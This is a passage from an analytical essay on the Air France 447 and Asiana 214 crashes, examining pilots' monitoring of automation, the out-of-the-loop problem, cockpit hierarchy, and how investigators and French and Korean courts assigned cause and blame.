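The NTSB also noted "no 500 foot callouts" in its slides. The automatic voice announced the height, but neither pilot said whether the approach was stable. After the landing checklist and the instructor's remark about the glide path, nobody spoke for 11 seconds while the speed dropped from 134 knots to about 120.

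Even when the instructor did speak, his meaning was unclear. Lacagnina points out that "it's low" could have referred to speed or height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

### When the Asiana crew should have acted

According to the NTSB's account, the crew should have abandoned the landing at several points. The airline's rules required a go-around if the speed was more than 5 knots below target or if four path lights were red.

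| Time | Seconds before impact | What the crew could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 11:27:15 | 35 | At 500 feet, the descent was too fast and the engines were idling |
| 11:27:23 | 27 | The speed fell more than 5 knots below target |
| 11:27:31 | 19 | All four path lights were red |
| 11:27:39 | 11 | The low-speed alert sounded, at about the last moment when a go-around would probably have worked |
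| 11:27:43 | 7 | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, too late |

Bramble's detection times, 17 seconds for the instructor and at least 24 for the pilot flying, are consistent with counting from 500 feet, when the speed fell below its target. That would mean the instructor noticed at about 200 feet, as he recalled, and still had around seven seconds to begin a successful go-around.

The NTSB attributed this last delay to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion over roles. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around. Bramble said this confusion might have come from inconsistencies in Asiana's policies on who had the authority to start one.

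The observer behind them also recalled noticing the low speed at around 200 feet. He saw the red band on the speed scale moving up but did not call it out. He had spoken up earlier about the descent rate, when he had a published limit to cite. Below 500 feet he could no longer see the runway or the path lights from his seat, so he could not easily judge the approach as a whole.

### Fatigue

Four days after the crash, NPR reported that both pilots had slept for eight hours the night before the trip, according to then NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman. The NTSB nevertheless listed fatigue as a contributing factor in its final report. The aircraft hit the seawall at 3:28 a.m. Seoul time, when the pilots' body clocks favored sleep, and investigators found that the pilot flying had slept too little just before the flight. Both men had about five hours away from the controls during the crossing, which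 must have helped somewhat.

The NTSB wrote only that fatigue "likely degraded" the Asiana crew's performance. Fatigue can make a pilot check the airspeed less often, but so can a heavy workload or trust in the autothrottle, and nobody can separate these effects afterwards.

The crew of Air France 447 may also have been tired. The autopilot disconnected at 11:10 p.m. in Rio and 4:10 a.m. in Paris, after the crew had spent three nights in Brazil. The captain had woken the pilot monitoring less than 20 minutes earlier. The BEA examined fatigue but did not include it among the causes.

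### How well people monitor automation

The Asiana pilots checked the airspeed too little partly because they trusted the autothrottle to hold it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that trust in automation can affect performance in this way. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a target centred by hand and manage fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. They also had to catch the faults that the system missed.

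The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the faults the automation missed, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. But when people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught nearly all of these faults, however reliable the automation was.

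The last result matters for Asiana 214 because the pilot flying was steering by hand while he relied on the autothrottle. The experiment suggests that inattention to automation comes partly from having other work to do. It probably understates the problem, since the automation in the experiment failed several times an hour, while an airline pilot may go years without seeing an autothrottle fail to hold speed. But airspeed is one of the first things pilots learn to check, and the participants had no comparable habit.

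Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. It also found that teams as well as individuals can rely too much on automated advice, so a second pilot may miss the same things as the first. All three men in the Asiana cockpit missed the change to HOLD.

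Pilots with little to do can let their minds wander. In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 airline pilots fly an arrival into New York in a Boeing 747 simulator, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. As advocates of automation had hoped, the pilots spent more of their thoughts on the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead, when they used more automation (56%) than when they used less (29%). But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts had nothing to do with it, compared with 7% when it was going badly. The figure reached 25% when they were not interacting with the automation. People in general let their minds wander about 30% of the time, according to Motherboard's *Cockpit Automation Is Killing Pilots' Attention Spans*, so pilots are not unusually inattentive by this measure.

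Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, then tested monitoring directly. Pilots watched a simulated automated flight and had to call out certain altitudes as the aircraft passed them. Some missed callouts because they tired from watching continuously, some because they were busy with other tasks, and some because they were daydreaming. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* reports that the researchers were surprised by how many callouts the pilots missed and how often they admitted to mind wandering. Interruptions caused further misses, although they might have been expected to relieve the boredom. Casner called watching over a computer "incredibly trying, if not impossible" to do well, and Schooler thought machines should do more of the monitoring.

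A missed altitude callout is a small lapse, and pilots may try harder when flying a real aircraft. These studies also fit Asiana 214 much better than Air France 447. The Air France pilots had been discussing the weather and adjusting the radar shortly before the disconnection. Boredom and complacency do not explain their worst monitoring, which came afterwards, when the automation was off and they were overloaded.

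### The cockpit hierarchy explanation

Many commentators blamed the Asiana crew's silence on Korean culture. Days after the crash, National Geographic (2013) revisited the writer Malcolm Gladwell's argument that junior pilots' reluctance to contradict their captains had contributed to earlier Korean accidents. The pilot and writer Patrick Smith doubted that the argument applied to Asiana 214, because South Korea had since overhauled its aviation system.

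There is some evidence for deference. According to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*, the pilot flying told investigators that he had not put on sunglasses because wearing them in front of his instructor would have been impolite. He also felt he "could not say he could not do" a visual approach when other pilots were doing them. He said deference made it hard to call for a go-around, but also that the airline encouraged junior pilots to speak up. VOA reported that Asiana's chief executive, Kim Soo-cheon, acknowledged that many of the airline's pilots worked within a "strict military order".

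People who accept this explanation disagree about who deferred to whom. Albright argues that the instructor and the observer held back because the pilot flying, who had joined Asiana two years before the instructor, was senior to them. However, the instructor was older, had more flying hours and was in command, and the pilot flying described deferring to him. In the transcript, the two captains call each other "sir".

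The Asiana 214 crew also voiced concerns. The instructor said three times that the aircraft was high and once that it was low. The observer, the most junior of the three, repeated the controller's speed instruction until the pilot flying acknowledged it, and later warned about the descent rate. Wings' *San Francisco crash highlights cockpit culture flaws* reported that he gave four warnings and that neither captain answered. Lacagnina counts three warnings. The observer told investigators that the pilots were slow to respond but did reduce the descent rate.

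The NTSB named nonstandard communication and the instructor's inadequate supervision in its probable cause and contributing factors, but not culture or hierarchy. Its findings added role confusion. Albright criticises the board for leaving culture out. Robert Francis, a former NTSB vice chairman, saw deference in the cockpit and wanted training to address it, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that he did not think it had caused the crash.

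Airline crews continue nearly all unstable approaches, so the Asiana 214 crew's failure to go around at 500 feet does not require a specifically Korean explanation. John McGraw, a former FAA official, told the Washington Examiner that reluctance to challenge superiors is "not just Asian", and that pilots in general dislike abandoning an approach because doing so looks bad. On Air France 447, which had a French crew, the pilot monitoring also let a less experienced colleague keep flying for too long.

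Deference is most plausible as an explanation for the final delay, between the instructor noticing the low speed and pushing the thrust levers forward, and for the pilot flying's reluctance to call a go-around himself. It cannot explain the 17 seconds before the instructor noticed, when neither captain realized the aircraft was too slow.

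## How far the out-of-the-loop explanation fits

Almost any botched takeover can be blamed on the out-of-the-loop problem afterwards, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts some failures and not others. It explains fairly well why Air France 447's pilots understood so little after the autopilot disconnected, but it explains poorly why one of them pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. It helps explain why nobody on Asiana 214 watched the airspeed, but only together with a false belief about the autothrottle.

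### What the experiments found

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions, did part of the work and then failed. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much they had lost track depended largely on how much control the system had left them. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive thinking, because someone who only follows a decision takes in less than someone who has to make it.

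A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The researchers ranked a system as more automated if it did more of these tasks, or a larger share of any one of them. An autopilot is more automated than a flight director because it carries out the action it chooses, whereas a flight director leaves that to the pilot.

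For each experiment, the analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is +1 if results always rise with more automation and −1 if they always fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
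| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Without ties, a correlation of −0.34 would mean that the less automated condition did better in about two out of three comparisons. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. One of the two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

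The meta-analysis also reports a much stronger correlation with manual performance, −0.90, for experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. An autopilot chooses actions, which puts it in the riskier category. But apparently only two of the six experiments in this group measured manual performance after a failure, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

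Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. The researchers also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, not by how large they were. The meta-analysis therefore supports the general idea, but cannot show how many seconds or feet an airline pilot loses by being out of the loop.

Later writers disagree about how far to trust such results. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's choice of studies as reasonable, but doubt that experiments like these can predict how people perform with complex systems. They would rather derive design principles from observations of complex work. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the idea of a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, argues that adjusting the model can address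 some of the criticism.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings from research on cars as mixed. For example, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, but results differed on whether automation changed drivers' workload.

### What the explanation predicts

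The table sets out five things one would expect to see if being out of the loop were the main problem.

| Prediction | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots had been watching the automation do the task | Yes | For speed only, as they believed |
| They were slow to notice trouble | Not the disconnection, but the climb and the stall | Yes, the falling speed |
| They struggled to work out what was wrong | Yes | Yes, but the misunderstanding predated the flight |
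| Unused skills let them down | Yes, in handling at high altitude | Partly, mainly in judging the descent |
| They did better after some time back in control | Briefly | No |

The last prediction is the most useful because it separates the out-of-the-loop problem from other reasons for flying badly. Wiener and Curry's "warmup" delay implies that a pilot should improve as he gets used to the controls. On Air France 447, the pilot flying did improve at first. In the 45 seconds after the disconnection, he levelled the wings and lowered the nose from about 11 degrees to 6.

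Then the long stall warning sounded, and the pilot pulled the stick back almost as far as he had the first time. A pilot who was only rusty and catching up should not have done this. He seems instead to have misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. The out-of-the-loop explanation can still be defended, because Bainbridge's plant operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to build up a picture of their process, and these pilots had less than one minute. But allowing that much time for catching up makes the explanation's prediction hard to disprove.

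On Asiana 214, the pilot flying had been choosing descent rates for more than two minutes before he disconnected the autopilot. He then flew by hand for about 80 seconds, during which his control of the approach got worse.

### Other crews who lost their airspeed

The best check on any explanation of Air France 447 is what other crews did in the same situation. The BEA studied recorded data and crew reports from thirteen A330 and A340 flights that had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It also compared reports and statements from crews in seventeen similar events, two of which were among the thirteen, for a total of 28 separate events.

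Five airlines operated the thirteen flights, with Air France and Qatar Airways operating four each. All were in cloud and turbulence, between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. Three were in air more than 10°C warmer than standard, as Air France 447 was. The longest continuous loss of airspeed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as the initial failure on any of Air France 447's displays.

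| | Thirteen comparison flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 | Yes |
| Aircraft went into alternate law | 13, once only temporarily | Yes |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Signs that the crew applied the official procedure | None | None |
| Crew failed to identify unreliable airspeed | 4 | No, they called out the loss |
| Deliberate descent | 5 | No |
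| Altitude otherwise | Within about 1,000 feet | Climbed about 2,900 feet, then fell |

All the crews had been supervising an autopilot in cruise, and many showed the weaknesses that the out-of-the-loop explanation predicts, including difficulty analysing the situation. Some of the seventeen could not decide which procedure applied among so many warnings. Others did not see the point of the unreliable airspeed procedure because they were already sure the speeds were unreliable. The BEA concluded that failure to apply the emergency manoeuvre was not specific to the Air France 447 crew.

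Air France 447's pilots identified the problem better than four of the thirteen crews did, so poor diagnosis alone cannot explain the crash. In alternate law, a crew that kept pitch and thrust roughly constant could be confused for several minutes without much happening.

Many of the seventeen crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation, and the BEA judged that other crews would probably also ignore a brief warning like Air France 447's first. But on five of the thirteen flights, the crew deliberately descended after a stall warning, once by 3,500 feet, which was a safe response whatever they thought of the warning. Only one of the warnings on these thirteen flights resulted from a distinct control input by a pilot. The others came from flying through turbulence in alternate law, and would have stopped soon if the pilots had held the aircraft steady.

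### What was particular to Air France 447

The BEA describes one more flight, which it left out of the thirteen because it had no crew report. On 12 November 2003, an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM was at 36,000 feet when ice blocked at least two of its airspeed probes. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8 degrees.

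Over the next four minutes the pilots made violent inputs, sometimes both at the same time. The nose rose as high as 13 degrees and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees, well into the range where Air France 447 was about to stall. The forces on the aircraft swung from nearly twice normal gravity to slightly below zero. Yet the altitude varied by less than 600 feet, because the pilots pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded.

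This TAM flight, which the BEA treats as another example of startle, weakens the idea that Air France 447's first pull was a freak error by one badly prepared pilot. The important difference is that the TAM pilots responded to the stall warning by lowering the nose, while Air France 447's pilot flying raised it and kept it up. His first pull also came at a bad moment, because the autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft.

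The out-of-the-loop explanation does not predict that difference, because both crews were out of the loop. The flight director's commands to climb, the pilot's wish to get above the cloud, or his fear of flying too fast may have contributed. One pilot's decisions under stress may also be partly due to chance.

Every crew in the comparison had been relying on an autopilot. The comparison can therefore show that being out of the loop was not enough to cause a crash, but not whether pilots who had been flying by hand would have done better. The rule requiring automatic altitude control at these heights prevents a fair test of that.

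### One shock and two defences

The BEA used the comparison to criticise what it called the safety model, the combination of aircraft design, procedures, training and assumptions about crews that is supposed to keep a flight safe. The model relies on two defences, with the crew first controlling the aircraft and then diagnosing the problem. The BEA listed the conditions these defences need to work, and Air France 447 met few of them.

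| What the model needs | What happened on Air France 447 |
|---|---|
| Signs that stand out enough to interrupt what the crew is doing | The autopilot alarm did, but the falling airspeeds did not |
| Signs that are credible and relevant | The first stall warnings were too short to be convincing |
| Information that quickly identifies the problem | No message named it |
| First actions so well rehearsed that the crew need not understand the problem | The pilots had practised them near the ground |
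| Nothing that suggests a different action | The flight director called for a climb |

The fourth condition, the most demanding, is that a pilot responds safely even without understanding what is happening. But Air France's version of the emergency manoeuvre applied only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, so pilots had to assess the situation before using a response meant for when they could not assess it.

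The BEA argues more broadly that one shock can defeat both defences, the crew's control of the flight path and their diagnosis of the fault. Once they lose control, the changing speed, pitch and altitude make the original fault harder to identify. When one cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common failure mode.

Invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose that pilots lose control in one such event in 100 and fail to diagnose the fault in one in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen in

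1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of events. If a single shock defeats both defences in one event in 500, they fail together at least 20 times as often. A safety assessment that multiplied the two probabilities would miss this.

None of the thirteen crews on the comparison flights seems to have used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, although all of them kept control. This suggests that crews were unlikely to use the procedure even without a severe shock, so safety depended on their ability to keep control without it.

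According to the BEA, nobody had noticed that the crews in the earlier incidents had not used the procedure, partly because the flights had ended well. The airline, Airbus and the authorities knew of the incidents but concluded that having a procedure limited the risk, since the aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. Their technical work concentrated on making the probes less likely to freeze.

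Regulators have since done more to help crews meet these expectations than to abandon them. European and US rules now require more relevant training, but EASA kept its severity rating for the airspeed failure even though the BEA doubted the assumptions behind it.

Much the same problem arose with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. In 2019, ten years after Air France 447, US investigators found that Boeing had made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to a fault without adequately considering the effect of several alerts at once. They asked the Federal Aviation Administration to have manufacturers account for this in their safety assessments.

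### A false belief on Asiana 214

Asiana 214 fits the usual story of a failed handover less well, because no system failure forced the pilot flying to take over. He selected flight level change, switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle himself. Cox (2014) points out that discussions of over-reliance often concern automation that fails, whereas here it worked as designed and the crew misunderstood it.

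The NTSB attributed the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation. According to AOPA, NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said the pilot expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do". On this view, the pilot was actively flying but mistaken about which tasks were his, rather than supervising inattentively.

The objection is strong, but the out-of-the-loop problem remains. A pilot can be in one control loop and out of another. The Asiana 214 pilot was steering by hand but believed the autothrottle was holding the speed. According to the Informa Markets article, the NTSB thought the crew's neglect of airspeed and thrust fitted the pattern seen in monitoring experiments.

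The false belief alone was not enough to cause an accident. The FAA test pilot who met the same behaviour in a 787 believed much the same thing, but he was watching the speed and eventually added thrust himself. For an accident to happen, someone also had to stop checking the airspeed, or the aircraft had to be so low that a late check was useless, and both were true of Asiana 214.

The belief still contributed much to the accident, because it gave the pilot a reason not to check the airspeed. Practice at taking over quickly would have helped him little, since he didn't know there was anything to take over. He needed to know what HOLD meant, or to get an alert early enough to correct his mistaken belief.

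Driving offers a loose parallel. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, treats adaptive cruise control, which automates a car's speed, as markedly different from automating the whole driving task. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, which also shows whether the car ahead is getting closer. A pilot on a visual approach can learn a good deal about the descent path by watching the runway, but very little about airspeed, which is on a display inside the cockpit. So even if the review's finding suggests that automating only speed is fairly safe in a car, it doesn't show the same for a visual approach.

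The out-of-the-loop problem explains least about how Asiana 214's approach first went wrong. Long reliance on computed guidance may have weakened the pilot's judgement of the descent, but he was also new to this kind of approach in a 777 and had not yet had a chance to build that skill in the aircraft.

### What two accidents can support

Writers choose these flights as examples because the takeovers ended in disaster, so they are good evidence that such a failure is possible. On Air France 447, qualified pilots lost control of a flyable airliner within a minute of an unmistakable alarm. On Asiana 214, three pilots did not notice that automatic speed control had ended, even though the weather was clear and a working airspeed display was in front of them. Designers can therefore no longer assume that having a trained pilot in the seat is enough to ensure a safe takeover.

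The two cases say nothing about how often takeovers fail. For that, one would need to count the takeovers that went well, and crews have little reason to report most of them. The BEA's 28 events are a start, but even they leave a wide range of possibilities. If one crew in ten lost control after this failure, the chance that 28 crews in a row would keep it is

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The true risk was probably far below one in ten, but the sample is too small to show how far. It is also not a random sample, because the investigators could study only events that had left enough information.

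According to the Flight Safety Foundation, William Bramble of the NTSB said that role confusion, reliance on automation, surprise and several other problems on Asiana 214 were common in other accidents. This suggests that the crew was not unusual. But accidents alone again can't show how often such problems lead to a crash, because the same problems may occur on many flights that land safely.

The accidents also cannot show that less automation would have been safer overall. In the experiments, automation helped during normal operation more consistently than it hurt after a failure, and airline flights are in normal operation nearly all the time. A fair comparison would have to count the accidents that automation prevents, which accident investigations do not cover.

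The two crashes are most relevant to systems in which failures are rare, the person must act within seconds, and the displays do not make clear what the machine has stopped doing. They do not show that less trained people supervising other machines must do worse than professional pilots. Pilots are selected, train in simulators and have a colleague beside them, but they also have unusually little time and cannot stop the aircraft while they think. Someone supervising a machine that can safely pause has an easier job, even with less training.

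## How investigators and courts assigned cause

Accident investigators try to prevent future crashes, while courts decide whether anyone should be held responsible for a crash that has already happened. This difference partly explains why the official reports on the two flights put the pilots' actions first and the most recent court rulings put the companies' failings first.

### What the BEA and the NTSB wrote

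The BEA states at the front of its final report that its investigations do not aim to apportion blame or liability. Its account of the causes starts with six events in order:

1. The measured airspeeds temporarily disagreed, probably because of ice in the probes, which disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law.
2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
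3. The crew did not connect the lost airspeeds with the procedure for them.
4. The pilot monitoring noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little.
5. The crew did not identify the approaching stall or react to it at once, and the aircraft left its flight envelope.
6. The crew never diagnosed the stall, so they did nothing that could have ended it.

The BEA attributed these events to a combination of factors. After earlier incidents, nobody had noticed that crews were not applying the unreliable airspeed procedure, or made sure that crews treated probe icing as a risk in cruise. The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual handling or in that procedure. Confusion and a poorly managed startle response weakened their teamwork. The cockpit did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed. The crew also did not act on the stall warning. The BEA listed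 six possible reasons for this, including little exposure to stalls in training and misleading guidance from the flight director.

The NTSB uses a different form. It names a "probable cause" and lists contributing factors separately. For Asiana 214 the probable cause had four parts:

1. The crew mismanaged the descent.
2. The pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control.
3. The crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
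4. The crew delayed the go-around after they knew the aircraft was too low and too slow.

The five contributing factors were the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately; the crew's nonstandard communication about those systems; the pilot flying's inadequate training in visual approaches; the instructor's inadequate supervision; and fatigue. According to Rosenkrans, investigator William Bramble said the board had listed the four failings in its statement in chronological order. He added that nobody detected the pilot flying's error with the automation, a fifth failing that the statement only implies.

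The NTSB ranked the causes. Its first list contains only things the crew did or failed to do, and the design of the aircraft comes second. The BEA did not rank its causes this way, but five of its six events also concern the crew, so the first list in each report gives much the same impression. The reports differ more in what follows. The BEA used its factors to explain why the crew acted as they did, and concluded that the design of the stall warning and the way airlines train pilots do not reliably produce the right response. The NTSB's statement contains no criticism that broad.

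Some board members emphasized design more when they spoke. In opening remarks quoted in AVweb's *NTSB*, acting chairman Christopher Hart cited the psychologist James Reason's view that designers had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" while trying to compensate for human unreliability. AOPA reported that Robert Sumwalt, who attached the separate statement on the 777's autothrottle to the accident report, said he did not believe the crew was incompetent. All four members nevertheless agreed to the recommendations the NTSB sent to the FAA.

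### The French case, from dismissal to conviction

French prosecutors can charge a company with manslaughter. The case against Airbus and Air France changed direction three times, on dates given in a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026).

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | Investigating judges in Paris dismiss the case |
| 12 May 2021 | The Court of Appeal's investigating chamber sends both companies to trial |
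| 17 April 2023 | The criminal court acquits both |
| 27 April 2023 | Prosecutors appeal |
| 29 September to 27 November 2025 | The Court of Appeal hears the case |
| 21 May 2026 | The Court of Appeal convicts both |

The court fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum for the offence, and ordered them to pay the full costs of the proceedings. Together the fines come to just under 2,000 euros for each person who died. The finding of guilt matters far more than the fines to companies of this size.

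The lower court that acquitted the companies in 2023 found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The two courts therefore disagreed mainly about causation.

Under French law since 2000, an individual who has caused a death only indirectly is guilty only if the fault was deliberate or especially serious, but ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. The link between the negligence and the death can be indirect, but it must be certain. The Court of Appeal described every fault it found as having contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that led to the deaths.

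### The six faults

The Paris Court of Appeal's *Les fautes retenues* lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. The table shows each fault alongside the closest point in the BEA's report.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought it prevented | Closest point in the BEA's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Its message screen did not explain the origin of the failure | A correct reaction in the first seconds | No clear display of the airspeed disagreement |
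| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident | A correct reaction to the stall | Little exposure to stalls in training |
| Airbus | It underrated the failure as "major" | Action by EASA, including grounding the aircraft | The assumptions behind "major" did not hold on this flight |
| Airbus | It was silent or slow in informing airlines | Earlier decisions on training | Failure to learn from earlier incidents |
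| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | A correct reaction to the failure | No high-altitude training |
| Air France | It took too little account of its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Useful information reaching its pilots | Failure to learn from earlier incidents |

The judges and the investigators largely agreed on what was wrong with the system around the pilots, but they differed in how sure they were that these faults contributed to the crash. The BEA offered its factors as a possible explanation and said only that its reasons for the crew's silence about the stall warning "could" have played a part, whereas the court needed to be certain that each fault was causally linked to the crash.

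The evidence for a causal link is strongest for training. Both of Air France 447's co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed only at low altitude. But the BEA had found that their training met the regulations and that the airspeed probes exceeded the certification standards. By convicting anyway, the court treated compliance with the rules as no defence to a charge of negligence.

The court thought Airbus should have added a screen message naming the fault as soon as incidents involving all three probes began. But the Air France 447 crew noticed the loss of speed readings without one, and other crews had kept control with the same screen. The missing message may well have made the confusion worse, though it is difficult to be certain that it did.

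A stall recovery procedure helps only if the crew reacts to the stall warning, and neither pilot mentioned the warning. But if the pilot flying set maximum thrust because he was using the old technique of powering out of a stall, a procedure that began with lowering the nose might have changed what he did next. The court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA was less sure that the crew could have recovered once the aircraft had fallen back to that height.

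Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident, which would have broken the causal chain between the company's conduct and the deaths. The court rejected this outright, writing that the argument did not survive an examination of the case file. It reasoned that because Airbus's faults had contributed to the crash, the pilots' errors could not have been its only cause. This reasoning is valid, but it gives no independent support to the conviction because it assumes, rather than shows, that the link between the companies' faults and the crash was certain.

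The ruling called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to an AFP report in Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). This makes more sense as a statement about who must answer for the deaths than about physical causes, which would be hard to reconcile with six indirect contributions and a sidestick that one of the pilots held back for most of the decisive minute. The judges could reach this conclusion without finding that the pilots flew well, and their summary does not suggest that they found so.

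### Was the failure "major"?

Certification authorities grade failures by their likely effect on the aircraft, the people aboard and the crew's ability to cope. Under European guidance, a "major" failure significantly increases the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, and should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure (*dangereux* in the French judgment) can overload the crew so much that the designer can no longer rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely, and should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours.

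The rating for lost airspeed therefore depends on a prediction about pilots. Airbus had kept it at "major". In the court's view, this prevented EASA from ordering changes to the procedure and training, and kept the aircraft from being grounded, which a "hazardous" rating would have allowed.

According to the BEA, EASA had analysed probe icing events before the accident, confirmed Airbus's severity rating of "major" and decided not to make new probes mandatory. It kept that rating after the accident. So the court convicted Airbus partly for a judgement that EASA shared. The court's explanation, that Airbus's underrating had stopped EASA from acting, is plausible for the period before June 2009, when the agency depended heavily on the manufacturer's analysis, but it does not explain why EASA kept the rating afterwards.

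The BEA took a position between the two. It wrote that the accident had not borne out the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the "major" rating, and that confirming the rating would require more study of how crews actually respond. The thirteen comparison flights support both sides, because their crews kept control but apparently without using the procedure on which the safety case relied. The rating probably rested on a mistaken view of how pilots respond. A conviction for negligence also requires that a careful manufacturer should have realised this by early 2009, which is less clear.

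### The companies' replies and appeals

Both companies said on the day of the judgment that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus expressed sympathy for the families in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's submissions at both stages. It did not mention that prosecutors had changed their minds and appealed the acquittal. According to Claims Journal, Air France said that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, and it acknowledged that a further appeal would prolong the case for the families.

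The Court of Cassation reviews questions of law and does not hear the evidence again, so the companies are unlikely to succeed by arguing that the pilots were more to blame. They could argue that the judges did not properly justify calling the causal link certain. If the court overturns a conviction, it usually sends the case to be retried on appeal. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the conviction was not yet final.

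### South Korea's sanction against Asiana

In November 2014 South Korea's transport ministry punished Asiana by ordering it to stop flying between Seoul's Incheon airport and San Francisco for 45 days, according to Aju News. Asiana went to court, arguing that an accident would normally lead to a fine. ch-aviation's *Asiana to continue San Francisco operations after court ruling* reports that the airline won an injunction to keep the route open until a full ruling, because stopping flights sooner could cause it serious financial loss.

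Asiana then lost the main case at every level. In February 2016, the Seoul Administrative Court held that Asiana "did not train its pilots sufficiently, and this resulted in the accident" (Kim (2016), in *Court supports suspension of Asiana's San Franciso flights over 2013 crash*). The court also found that the pilots had broken navigation rules and misjudged the landing. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension order on 17 October 2019 (Kim (2019), in *Top court confirms 45-day suspension on Asiana's San Francisco operation*). The suspension was due to run from 3 March to 16 April 2020, more than six and a half years after the crash, according to CBS News' *Asiana Airlines to Suspend Service to SFO Following Korea High Court Ruling*.

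Reuters reported that South Korea's Supreme Court called insufficient staff training the main cause. The NTSB had considered the same training but listed it as a contributing factor, below the crew's actions. These findings don't necessarily conflict on the facts. The NTSB was explaining how the flight came to hit the seawall, while the Korean courts had to decide whether the ministry could fairly punish Asiana, which depended on what the airline itself had done wrong. The courts had no reason in that case to rule on Boeing's autothrottle.

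Asiana expected the suspension to reduce its sales by about 11 billion won ($9.3 million). That is about 35 times the fine that Air France and Airbus each received in France for an accident that killed 228 people, although Asiana's lost profit would be smaller than its lost sales.

### The moral crumple zone

Both accidents raise the suspicion that pilots take the blame for problems that designers and managers created. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, developed this suspicion into a theory in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in automated systems, the human operator can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which they had limited control.

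Air France 447 is one of Elish's two main cases, together with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an earlier article by the concept's originators, called the flight the "clearest example". Elish starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Computers do most of the flying, but US rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. She argues that certification makes the mismatch worse. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot, where she locates the main causes of this crash. Because the autopilot met its own standard, only the pilots could be judged to have malfunctioned.

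She also looked at news coverage. A CNN story on the BEA's report opened with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned Airbus's knowledge of the icing problem only in its second half.

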